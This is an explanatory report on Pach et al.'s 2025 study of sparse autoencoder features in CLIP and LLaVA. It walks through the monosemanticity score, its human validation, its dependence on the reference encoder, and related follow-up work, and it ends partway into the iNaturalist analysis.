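# Monosemanticity scoring and steering with sparse autoencoders in vision-language models (Pach et al. 2025)

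## The paper and the methods it builds on

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach et al. (2025) study what single units in an image network respond to, and whether adjusting one changes how a chatbot describes a picture. The image network is usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The chatbot is LLaVA, a language model that receives its images through CLIP. They insert a sparse autoencoder (SAE) between the two. The SAE is a small network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a short list of active units, ideally one per concept.

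Pach et al. first contribute a score for how close a unit comes to responding to only one concept. The SAE's units score much higher than the coordinates of CLIP's own layers. The paper calls both kinds of unit "neurons", but this report uses the more common term "features" for the SAE's units and "original neurons" for CLIP's. They also report that fixing one feature at a chosen value can make LLaVA mention something that is not in the image, or omit something that is, without any change to the language model.

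Mateusz Pach, Shyamgopal Karthik, Quentin Bouniot and Zeynep Akata work at the Technical University of Munich, Helmholtz Munich and two associated Munich centres. Karthik is also at the University of Tübingen, and Serge Belongie is at the University of Copenhagen. The five posted a preprint in April 2025, revised it in June and finished the final version in November for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. In an earlier abstract, which is still on the lab's website, they emphasized that the features form hierarchies resembling the species taxonomy of iNaturalist, a database of wildlife photographs. They later replaced this point in the abstract with a user study, and after the June version they added a comparison with a rival steering method. They have also released the trained SAEs, so other groups can rerun the measurements.

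### How CLIP and LLaVA process an image

CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A language transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each a vector. The vision transformer gets its sequence by cutting an image into square patches. Cutting an image of H by W pixels into patches of P by P pixels gives HW/P² patches. The CLIP model here, ViT-L/14-336px, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and uses patches of 14 by 14, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position.

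Dosovitskiy and colleagues add one more token to the front of this sequence, the class (CLS) token, which corresponds to no part of the image. All 577 vectors then pass through 24 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to the token's existing vector, and the running sum is called the "residual stream". The CLS token serves as the summary of the whole image. It starts out identical for every image, so anything image-specific in it at the end must have come from the patches.

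In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained such an encoder together with a text encoder on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step they took 32,768 pairs, projected the image and text summaries into a shared space (768 dimensions for this model), and adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the mismatched ones. No one gave CLIP a list of concepts to represent. It learned concepts because they help to tell captions apart, so finding out what they are takes work.

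CLIP can compare an image with a text, but it cannot generate text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA by connecting CLIP's vision encoder to Vicuna, an open language model. A learned projection converts each of CLIP's patch tokens into a vector of the same size as Vicuna's word embeddings, and Vicuna receives these vectors together with the embedded words of the user's question. Pach and colleagues steer LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. This version replaces the original linear projection with a two-layer network and uses the 336-pixel CLIP. CLIP's weights stayed frozen while LLaVA trained, so an SAE trained only on CLIP activations can be used to steer LLaVA without retraining.

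Pach and colleagues compute their CLIP scores on CLS tokens but steer on patch tokens, and the difference between the two matters. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, retrained LLaVA-1.5 with the CLS token as its only visual input. They tested it on pairs of images that differ in whether one object is to the left or the right of another. The normal model matched both images in a pair to the right caption 68.9% of the time. The CLS-only model did so 8.7% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. So the patch tokens hold spatial detail that the CLS token lacks, at least in a form that LLaVA can use.

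### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A token at one of these layers is a list of 1,024 numbers. An obvious way to find out what CLIP represents is to pick one coordinate, an original neuron, and look at the images that activate it most. These images often have little in common. Pach and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds strongly to both cellphones and rulers. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic, while a monosemantic unit responds to just one, such as parrots.

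One common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, holds that a network stores a concept as a direction in the space of activations, a weighted combination of many neurons, rather than in a neuron of its own. A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent many more concepts than it has neurons, provided that few of them appear in the same image. As a result, each neuron contributes a little to many concepts. On this account, the cellphone and ruler directions involve the same neuron only by coincidence.

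The paper uses this hypothesis as motivation but doesn't test it. The example is also somewhat ambiguous, because cellphones and rulers are both small, flat, oblong things with markings on them, and a neuron that responds to such things would be coherent. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on what one accepts as a single concept, so any score has to build in some definition of one.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

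If concepts are directions and each activation vector is a mixture of a few of them, the task is to recover the directions from many such vectors. An SAE is trained to do this without labels. Its input is an activation vector v with d numbers, here d = 1,024.

The encoder subtracts a learned bias b and multiplies the result by a matrix W_enc, which gives one number for each of ω features. The width ω is d times the "expansion factor" ε, so an expansion factor of 64 means 65,536 features. An activation function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero:

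φ(v) = σ(W_encᵀ(v − b))

The decoder multiplies the surviving activations by a second matrix and adds the bias back, which yields a reconstruction v̂ of the original vector:

v̂ = W_decᵀφ(v) + b

Each feature has its own row in W_dec, and that row is a direction in CLIP's activation space. The reconstruction is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its activation, plus the bias. This makes steering possible, because raising one activation by hand moves the reconstruction along that feature's direction, and the later parts of the model process the altered vector as though it had come from the image.

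Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L(v) = R(v) + λS(v)

R measures the reconstruction error, usually as the squared distance ‖v − v̂‖². S measures how much the SAE uses its features, and λ weights S relative to R. In the simplest version, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and S is the sum of the activations. Without S, a wide SAE could more or less copy its input, and we would learn nothing from its features. Adding S pushes the SAE to represent each image with few features, which works best when the features match patterns that recur across many images. The loss doesn't directly reward interpretability, so whether the features are interpretable is an empirical question that requires a measurement.

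### BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

The penalty S is awkward in practice because λ controls the number of active features only indirectly. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the K largest activations for each input, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK, which Pach and colleagues use throughout, applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. With K = 20 and batches of 4,096, the SAE keeps the 81,920 largest activations in the batch, so a cluttered picture might get forty features and a plain one five. Pach and colleagues describe K as the maximum number of active features, but under BatchTopK it is the average number per input.

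The Matryoshka SAE takes its name from the Russian nesting dolls and alters only the reconstruction term, so it combines with BatchTopK. It puts the features in a fixed order and divides them into nested groups, each of which must reconstruct the input on its own:

R(v) = Σₘ ‖v − v̂ₘ‖²

Here v̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone, and the sum runs over the group sizes, which Pach and colleagues set at 6.25%, 18.75%, 43.75% and 100% of the width. For an SAE with 1,024 features, the groups end at features 64, 192, 448 and 1,024, so each step adds roughly twice as many features as the one before.

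The features are nested so that the first 64 have to reconstruct every image passably by themselves. This favours broad concepts, and the later features can then fill in detail. An ordinary SAE has no such pressure, so once it is wide enough to have a feature for every breed of dog, a general feature for dogs improves its reconstructions very little.

### The training set-up

To score monosemanticity, Pach and colleagues ran ImageNet photographs through CLIP and stored the CLS token after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23, and after the final projection into the space that CLIP shares with text. They trained SAEs of both types at each point, with expansion factors of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64. They also trained SAEs on three other vision encoders, SigLIP, AIMv2 and WebSSL, to see whether the results depend on CLIP.

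The SAE for steering is a different one:

| | SAEs for scoring CLIP | SAE for steering LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | CLS token of each image | two random patch tokens per image |
| Position in CLIP | layers 11, 17, 22, 23 and final projection | layer 22 |
| Type | BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
| Expansion factor | 1 to 64 | 64 |

Pach and colleagues probably chose layer 22 because of LLaVA. If the numbering of CLIP's 24 layers starts at zero, layer 22 is the second to last. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the LLaVA paper, Liu and colleagues found that features from before CLIP's last layer gave slightly higher accuracy on a set of science questions (90.92%) than features from the last layer (89.96%). They guessed that the last layer focuses on global properties of the image at the expense of local detail.

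At layer 22, the scores and the steering therefore concern different features, learned from different tokens. The two sets may not behave alike. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on CLIP at about the same time, found in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* that sparsity patterns differ by layer and by type of token.

Pach et al. trained every SAE for 100,000 steps on batches of 4,096 vectors with the Adam optimiser. The learning rate was 16/(125√ω) for ω features, or 0.004 for 1,024 features and 0.0005 for 65,536. One A100 graphics card was enough. The default K is 20.

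ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, or roughly 1,280 images per class. If the SAEs trained on all of them, they saw each CLS vector about 320 times. With twenty active features per image, the average feature in a 1,024-wide SAE is active on 25,000 images. In the 65,536-wide SAE, it is active on about 390, less than a third of a class. Features in a very wide SAE are therefore narrow almost by construction.

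### Earlier work on sparse autoencoders

Most earlier SAE research dealt with language models, where researchers had used the features to interpret and steer the models. There was less work on vision. In April 2024 Hugo Fry, posting on the forum LessWrong as hugofry, presented an SAE, also trained on ImageNet, for a CLIP vision transformer. Later groups used SAEs to build interpretable image classifiers or to look for concepts that several vision models share. In 2025, Joseph and colleagues still called the approach underexplored in vision.

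Pach and colleagues say the field lacked a metric for single units. Without one, a researcher has to inspect each feature's top images by eye, which is impractical for a layer of 65,536 features. The claim is fair but slightly too strong. The page with Fry's results already compares features by label entropy (how mixed the ImageNet classes are among a feature's top images) and notes that the dog features mix many breeds. Label entropy describes single features, but it requires labelled images and treats two breeds of terrier as no more alike than a terrier and a teapot. Pach and colleagues replace the labels with a graded measure of how similar two images are.

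## How the monosemanticity score works and how well it matches human judgement

The monosemanticity score (MS) is computed using embeddings from a second image model, the reference encoder. Pach and colleagues use DINOv2 by default, which Meta trained on images without captions or labels. The more similar the embeddings of the images that strongly activate a unit, the higher the unit's score.

### The formula

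DINOv2 turns each image x into a vector E(x). The similarity of images n and m is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

s_nm = E(x_n)·E(x_m) / (|E(x_n)| |E(x_m)|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarities don't depend on the unit being scored, so the same set can be used for every unit in every SAE.

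The next ingredient is the unit's activation a_n on each image. Some units reach much larger values than others, so Pach and colleagues rescale each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1:

ã_n = (a_n − min a) / (max a − min a)

The image that activates the unit most gets 1, and the one that activates it least gets 0. An SAE feature is off for most images, so most images get 0.

Each pair of images then gets a weight, the product of its two activations:

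r_nm = ã_n ã_m

A pair has full weight only if both images activate the unit to the maximum. It has no weight if either image leaves the unit at its minimum. MS is the average similarity under these weights, with both sums running over all pairs of different images:

MS = Σ r_nm s_nm / Σ r_nm

Pach and colleagues weight every image by how strongly it activates a unit, rather than averaging the similarities among a fixed number of top images, such as sixteen. They chose this because units differ in how specialised they are, so no fixed number suits all of them. ImageNet's validation set, which they use for scoring, has 50 photographs of each class. A feature for one breed of dog might respond to 50 images and a feature for dogs in general to thousands, so sixteen images would be about a third of the first group but a tiny fraction of the second. Weighting every image also counts weaker responses,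 which matters for a unit whose strongest images are all parrots but which responds at half strength to phones.

The 50,000 validation images form about 1.25 billion pairs, but the sum has a shortcut. If e_n is the embedding of image n scaled to length 1, then

Σ r_nm s_nm = ½(‖Σ ã_n e_n‖² − Σ ã_n²)

so it is enough to add up the weighted embeddings once per unit. The shortcut also gives another way to picture the score. For a unit that is active on many images, MS is roughly the squared length of their weighted average embedding. Embeddings that point the same way produce a long average, and scattered ones largely cancel out.

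### A worked example

Suppose there are only four images: two parrots, a phone and a ruler. The parrots have a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has 0.05.

One unit has activations of 1 and 0.8 on the parrots and 0 on the other two. Only the parrot pair has any weight, so MS is simply that pair's similarity, 0.80. Another unit has activations of 1 and 0.5 on the parrots, 0.8 on the phone and 0 on the ruler:

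| Pair | Weight r | Similarity s | r × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| parrot 1, parrot 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| parrot 1, phone | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| parrot 2, phone | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| three pairs with the ruler | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.7 | | 0.46 |

Its MS is 0.46/1.7, or 0.27. The phone makes up most of the weight and adds almost no similarity.

In the June 2025 preprint, Pach and colleagues divided by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With six pairs, the two units would score 0.11 and 0.08. The parrot unit would get a low score because it ignores the phone and the ruler, as a parrot unit should. The effect would be much worse on real data. A typical feature in the 1,024-wide SAE is active on about 2% of images, so only about 0.04% of pairs have any weight and its score couldn't exceed 0.0004. Yet the preprint lists top scores between 0.57 and 1.00 for the SAEs on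 CLIP, and these didn't change when the final version corrected the formula, so the code was almost certainly right and the mistake was only in the write-up.

### The user study

To compare MS with human judgement, Pach and colleagues hired 71 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each of 1,000 questions showed two grids of images, one for each of two units, with the 16 ImageNet training images that activated that unit most. Workers answered "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people answered each question, and the majority answer was used. Workers earned two cents per answer, or $60 in total. The median worker gave 24 answers and the busiest gave 205.

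The units came from CLIP's final layer, from a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE trained on that layer, and from a BatchTopK SAE trained on SigLIP. The majority chose the unit with the higher MS in 82.8% of cases. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. (The main text of the June preprint gives older, lower figures, with 79.0% overall.) The preprint's appendix has the full breakdown, along with a second set of agreement rates that use CLIP ViT-B, a smaller CLIP model, as the reference encoder:

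| Gap in MS (DINOv2) | Pairs | Agreement, DINOv2 | Agreement, CLIP ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% | 82% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% | 100% |

The steady rise in agreement as the gap in MS widens is good evidence that MS tracks something people can see. The overall figure of 82.8% is less informative because Pach and colleagues balanced the number of pairs across the nine bands, giving every size of gap equal weight. Small gaps would be far more common among pairs drawn at random. In the study's Matryoshka SAE, the scores average 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so two random features typically differ by about 0.2. Around that gap, people agreed with MS about 70% of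 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

For gaps under 0.1, MS may not be informative. With 126 pairs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so 56.6% is compatible with chance. It would help to know how often the three workers agreed, since a close pair may have no right answer. The preprint's description of the released data lists only the majority's choice for each pair, so outsiders can't calculate the workers' agreement rate from those files.

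The workers saw only each unit's top 16 images, whereas MS uses all 50,000 validation images, so the study can't show whether the score treats weaker responses sensibly. If a unit's top 16 images were all parrots, the workers couldn't tell whether it also responded more weakly to many unrelated images.

The wording of the question also matters, because asking which set "looks more similar" comes close to asking people to do by eye what DINOv2 does with vectors. Similar images are good evidence of a single concept, but images of a single concept can also look different. A unit that responded to everything made of glass would have windows, bottles and spectacles in its grid, so it would probably get low ratings from the workers and a low MS. The study supports Pach and colleagues' conclusion that MS aligns with "human perception of similarity". It gives weaker support to the broader claim in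 their introduction, that people see the higher-scoring unit as more focused on one concept.

Pach et al. have released their results as a benchmark, so other scores for single units can be checked against the same human answers. ExplainableML's *sae-for-vlm* code repository includes three files: the 1,000 pairs with the human choices and the MS values under both encoders, the top 16 images of each unit, and each unit's activations on all the validation images.

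### Dependence on the reference encoder

A monosemanticity score (MS) is hard to interpret without knowing which encoder supplied the image similarities. CLIP's original neurons have an average MS of 0.0135 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with CLIP ViT-B. A unit that is about equally active on every image gives every pair about the same weight, so its MS is close to the average similarity of the whole image set. That average is high in CLIP's embedding space, even when the photographs are unrelated.

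Embeddings are anisotropic when they crowd together in one part of the space instead of spreading out in all directions. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured this on Mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The mean cosine similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They then trained SAEs on all three models and scored them with each model as the reference encoder. The scores followed the same order whichever model the SAE came from, with CLIP giving the highest MS, then BLIP2, then DINOv3. MS values from papers that used different reference encoders are therefore not comparable.

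Comparisons within one encoder are safer, and a simplified case shows why. Suppose all embeddings share a common component that adds the same amount c to every similarity. If s′ is the similarity in the remaining dimensions, then s = c + (1 − c)s′. MS is a weighted average of similarities, so it changes in the same way:

MS = c + (1 − c)MS′

Anisotropy of this kind raises the scores and narrows their spread but doesn't change the order of the units. Real encoders don't follow this pattern exactly, but the averages in the preprint fit it fairly well. For the Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's final layer with expansion factor 4, the mean MS is 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP ViT-B. These means lie 0.22 and 0.27 of the way from the original neurons' average under the same encoder to 1.

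Pach and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the objection. Their main results all use DINOv2, whose baseline is close to zero, and the human answers in the table fit the two encoders about equally well, with agreement rates never more than six points apart. But the same gap in scores means something different under each encoder. When Pach and colleagues sorted the pairs by their CLIP scores instead, a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 brought 93% agreement, compared with 71% under DINOv2. The study supports using MS to rank units, but not reading its values on an absolute scale.

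DINOv2 also has the advantage of not being the model under study. If CLIP supplied both the features and the similarities, a feature could score well because its images are close together in CLIP's space, even if they have little else in common. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which also uses MS, points out in a footnote that Pach and colleagues keep the two models separate. In most of their comparisons, Filus and Pokuciński instead scored each model's SAEs with that same model. CLIP's SAEs scored highest every time, as one would expect from the anisotropy alone.

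Still, the score depends on how the separate encoder measures similarity. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so it may place images far apart if they share only a theme or a printed word. CLIP could well have a monosemantic feature for either, and MS would score that feature too low.

### The Tversky Monosemanticity Score

Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which doesn't need a reference encoder. It is based on the work of the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1977 described the similarity of two things in terms of the features they share and the features only one of them has. TMS uses the SAE's own features for this comparison.

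To compute it, they first list the features that are active on each image, counting a feature as active if it exceeds its mean activation on the training data. For a given feature, they then take pairs of images that activate it, up to 1,000 pairs, and compare the two lists. The similarity of images n and m, with lists B_n and B_m, is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

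|B_n ∩ B_m| / |B_n ∪ B_m|

TMS is the average score over the pairs. If one photograph activates features for wings, beaks and feathers, and another activates features for wings, beaks and branches, they share two of the four features and the pair scores 0.5. A wings feature that always activates alongside beaks and feathers gets a high TMS. A feature that responds to both birds and staplers gets a low TMS because the two kinds of image have few other features in common.

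TMS and MS often agree on which features are monosemantic. Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each model, varying the type, the width and the number of active features K, and computed the rank correlation between the two scores across each SAE's features. For DINOv3, the correlation exceeded 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs. It ranged from 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP.

Pach et al. attribute the wide range of correlations for CLIP to its anisotropy, but this can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP is equally anisotropic in all 18 cases. With K = 64, its correlations (0.78 to 0.90) are as high as DINOv3's. The three lowest values all come from BatchTopK SAEs with K = 10. Those SAEs also seem to have lost a good deal of information, since a simple classifier given their activations identified the right class only 56% to 71% of the time, compared with 90% for CLIP's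 original embeddings. Poor SAEs may explain the low correlations better than CLIP's anisotropy does.

Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predict the effect of deleting features. They trained a linear classifier on each SAE's activations, set the N features with the largest weights for a class to zero, and measured how much the classifier's accuracy on that class dropped. If an SAE represents a concept with a few monosemantic features, deleting them should reduce accuracy a lot. They correlated the accuracy drop with the SAE's average TMS and average MS.

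For CLIP, TMS predicted the loss better than MS, with correlations of 0.78 for one deleted feature and 0.86 for four, against 0.72 and 0.65 for MS. With 16 or more deletions, neither score had a significant correlation. MS was the better predictor for DINOv3 at every number of deletions tested, and for BLIP2 up to eight deletions. Each correlation is based on only 18 SAEs, a small sample for distinguishing values this close. The number of active features per image (K) may also explain much of the effect. When fewer features are active, each carries more of the information, so deleting one does more damage whether or not it represents a single concept.

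K also affects TMS directly. Both images in a pair activate the feature being scored, so they always share at least one active feature. If each image has ten active features and the pair shares only that one, the pair scores 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active features per image, it scores 1/127, or about 0.008. The baseline for TMS therefore varies with K rather than with the encoder.

The bigger assumption is that a concept appears alongside the same other concepts from one image to the next. Filus and Pokuciński say that this suits natural photographs, where wings tend to appear with beaks. It suits a feature for the colour red much less well, since red cars, roses and fire engines have few other features in common. Such a feature would get a low TMS however cleanly it picked out red. Features can also fire together spuriously, which would raise the score. As a safeguard, Filus and Pokuciński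 suggest checking how much the embeddings of a feature's images vary, but those embeddings come from the model under study, so the check brings back some of the dependence on geometry that TMS was meant to remove.

They compared TMS with MS, with this variance and with the deletion results, but not with human judgements. A direct comparison with human judgements would require rerunning the SAEs, because computing TMS requires every feature that is active on an image, and the benchmark's files cover only the units in the user study.

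## What the scores show about SAE features and original neurons

The best of the 768 original neurons in CLIP's final layer has a monosemanticity score (MS) of 0.01, while the best feature of a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of units scores 0.82. Pach and colleagues take this as evidence that sparse reconstruction separates concepts by itself, since the SAE has no extra units to spread them over.

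In Pach and colleagues' preprint, the average scores are much lower than the best feature's score. R² is the share of variance in CLIP's activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| Expansion factor | Units | Best MS | Average MS (± standard deviation) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 768 | 0.01 | 0.0135 ± 0.0002 | – |
| 1 | 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 ± 0.17 | 66.8% |
| 2 | 1,536 | 0.91 | 0.20 ± 0.18 | 71.6% |
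| 4 | 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 ± 0.19 | 74.1% |
| 8 | 6,144 | 0.93 | 0.22 ± 0.19 | 76.0% |
| 16 | 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 ± 0.19 | 77.6% |
| 64 | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 ± 0.16 | 78.2% |

According to the abstract, width is one of the two strongest influences on monosemanticity. Wider SAEs do have a higher-scoring best feature and more features above any given score, but the average score peaks at expansion factor 4 and is lower at the largest width than at the smallest.

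Features that score 0.9 are easy to recognise. One responds to close-ups of koalas, another to hockey. Scores nearer the average are harder to interpret. Filus and Pokuciński show a feature with an MS of about 0.3, from an SAE on DINOv3, whose top images mix animals, textures, boats and food. They used a different reference encoder, so their score isn't exactly comparable, but a score well above the baseline doesn't guarantee that a feature represents a single concept.

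Pach and colleagues also report that at equal width, about 90% of the SAE features score higher than the original neurons. The neurons' scores are so close together that this amounts to scoring above 0.0135.

### Layers, SAE types and other encoders

The average score of the SAE features rises towards the end of CLIP. With expansion factor 4, the Matryoshka SAEs average 0.05 at layer 11, 0.11 at layer 17 and 0.22 to 0.23 from layer 22 onwards. The highest score falls, from 0.95 at layer 11 to 0.89 at the final layer. Poor reconstruction can't explain the low average at layer 11, because R² is about 74% at both layers. Perhaps the features halfway through CLIP respond to textures or layouts that don't make images similar in DINOv2's embeddings, but the scores alone can't show whether this is the reason.

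Narrow BatchTopK SAEs without the nested groups score somewhat lower than Matryoshka SAEs of the same width. On the final layer, their best feature scores 0.57 and their average is 0.12 at expansion 1, rising to 0.78 and 0.19 at expansion 4. But they reconstruct about three percentage points more of the variance at these widths. At expansion 64, the two types have the same best score and the same average.

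Pach and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other encoders. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from image-text pairs, AIMv2 learned to predict both images and text, and WebSSL learned from images alone. The best original neuron scores 0.01 in all of them:

| Encoder | Best feature, expansion 1 | Best feature, expansion 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| SigLIP | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| AIMv2 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
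| WebSSL | 0.79 | 0.92 |

So the result doesn't depend on training with captions. The preprint also gives average scores for SigLIP, with CLIP ViT-B as the reference encoder. At expansion factor 1, the SAE features on the last layer average 0.61, compared with 0.48 for the original neurons. The SAE features at three earlier layers average only 0.50 to 0.52.

### The cost of sparsity

K, the average number of active features per image, has a larger effect on the average score than width does:

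| K | R² | Average MS | Best MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

The preprint's caption gives the expansion factor as 16, which is almost certainly wrong. The K = 20 row matches the expansion-1 SAE in every figure, and the expansion-16 SAE has an R² of 77.6%.

The K = 1 row shows that an SAE can have a high MS and still describe images poorly. With one active feature per image, the SAE roughly sorts ImageNet into 768 groups. The groups are fairly coherent, so the score is high, but the SAE can no longer describe a picture as a dog plus a sofa plus a window, which is most of what an SAE is for. It also fails to explain two thirds of the variance. Pach and colleagues chose K = 20 as a compromise.

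Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, found the same trade-off in TopK SAEs with 8,192 features. On CLIP, raising K from 32 to 128 lifted R² from 0.775 to 0.873 and lowered the average MS from 0.498 to 0.424. (They used the model under study as its own reference encoder, so these levels aren't comparable with those of Pach and colleagues.)

Jacquier and colleagues also found that the trade-off isn't fixed. Ordinary TopK training doesn't penalize the activations that the SAE discards, so a feature can be weakly active for inputs unrelated to its concept. They added a penalty on these activations. With K = 64 on CLIP, the average MS rose from 0.464 to 0.505 while R² stayed at 0.824. With K = 32 on a vision transformer trained with class labels, it rose from 0.346 to 0.474, again with no loss of reconstruction.

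Jacquier and colleagues also included a check based on ImageNet's labels, which is useful because using the model to evaluate its own features could have inflated these results. For each feature, they found the most common class among the images that activate it and measured that class's share of those images. The penalty raised the average share from 22% to 28% for CLIP at K = 32, and from 24% to 38% for the other transformer. So the features did improve, but most of the images that activate them still come from outside their main class.

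### Why the original neurons score so low

An original neuron would score close to 0.01 even if its top images were perfectly coherent. Pach and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their formula.

Suppose a neuron's rescaled activation is 1 on 50 photographs of parrots and about 0.5 on the other 49,950 validation images. Its top images are all parrots, but each pair of other images still gets a weight of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and there are over a billion such pairs against 1,225 pairs of parrots. The parrot pairs make up about 0.0004% of the total weight, so the neuron's MS is essentially the average similarity of the whole image set. If 0.5 is subtracted from every activation and the results are rescaled, only the parrot pairs keep any weight. If their similarity is 0.8, the score rises to 0.8, even though the ranking of the images hasn't changed.

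When Pach and colleagues run a trained BatchTopK SAE, it sets each feature's activation to zero if it falls below that feature's threshold. The original neurons have no threshold, so they have some value on every image, and after rescaling most of those values probably lie in the middle of the range.

The published scores fit this argument. The original neurons average 0.0135 at all five points in CLIP, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. This uniformity makes sense if each neuron's score is the average similarity of ImageNet photographs, since it would be strange for hundreds of neurons at five depths to be equally polysemantic.

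In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) tested how much of the score comes from sparsity. They used AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that turn satellite data into a vector for each ten-metre pixel of land. They calculated that a unit equally active everywhere would score 0.262 on their images. The two models' original dimensions averaged 0.265 and 0.263.

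They then trained only the encoder of an SAE, keeping its decoder directions frozen at random values. Such an SAE is sparse but hasn't learned a dictionary of concepts. On AlphaEarth it averaged 0.437, while ordinary SAEs averaged 0.463 to 0.472. Its gain over the 0.262 baseline was therefore 83% to 87% of theirs. On Tessera it was 64% to 66%.

Satellite patches differ from ImageNet photographs, so the share could well be smaller for CLIP. Still, the jump from 0.01 to 0.82 must partly reflect sparsity, and we can't tell from Pach and colleagues' comparison how much. A fairer test would compute MS after thresholding each original neuron so that it is active on as few images as a typical feature. Their tables include neither this control nor results for a frozen decoder.

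None of this makes the original neurons monosemantic. The cellphone-and-ruler neuron is a real example of one whose top images look mixed, regardless of the formula. The released user study data should allow someone to pick out the original neurons and see how often people preferred an SAE feature's top images.

Comparisons between SAEs with the same K are more reliable, since all their features have thresholds and similar overall sparsity. The differences between layers and between SAE types don't depend on the original neurons' scores.

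### What a best score of 1.00 means

The best score in a layer tends to rise with the number of features, even if the features don't improve, because there are more chances of an extreme value. Features in wide SAEs are also active on fewer images, which adds to this effect. On CLIP's final layer, the average feature is active on about 1,300 validation images at expansion 1 but about 23 at expansion 64, and many features must be active on even fewer.

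A feature active on only two photographs would score 1.00 if they were nearly identical. This probably happened at expansion 64, where both SAE types reach 1.00 at every layer. Different photographs of koalas score about 0.9, so a perfect score is more likely to come from near-duplicates than from an unusually pure concept.

The lowest MS among Matryoshka features on the final layer falls from 0.01 at expansion 1 to −0.12 at expansion 64. A feature that is active on two unrelated images gets whatever similarity those two images happen to have, so small samples make both the high and low scores more extreme.

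Benson and colleagues guarded against this by excluding features active on fewer than 20 samples and comparing best scores only between SAEs of equal width. Even so, the best feature with random decoder directions scored about 0.80 on AlphaEarth, close to the 0.81 to 0.85 scored by the best features of the ordinary SAEs. The average separated the two kinds of SAE more reliably. In Pach and colleagues' data, the rise in the average from 0.0135 to 0.16 at equal width is therefore more informative than the rise in the maximum, although the threshold problem affects both.

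### Broad concepts and the iNaturalist test

MS also gives higher scores to narrower concepts. Suppose two photographs of the same breed of dog have a similarity of 0.6, and two of different breeds 0.2. A feature that is active on only one breed scores 0.6. A feature that is equally active on a hundred breeds scores barely more than 0.2, because only about 1% of its pairs show the same breed. The dog feature therefore scores about a third as high as a beagle feature, even though "dog" is as much a single concept as "beagle".

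Pach and colleagues tested whether Matryoshka SAEs learn broad features as well as narrow ones, as they are meant to. They trained one on CLIP's embeddings of iNaturalist photographs, with nested groups that end at 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features, matching the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the database. For each feature, they took the top 16 images and recorded the depth of the lowest branch of the taxonomy that each pair of species shares. A depth of 2 means the pair shares a phylum, 3 a class and 4 an order.

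| Group | Average depth | Average MS | Best MS |
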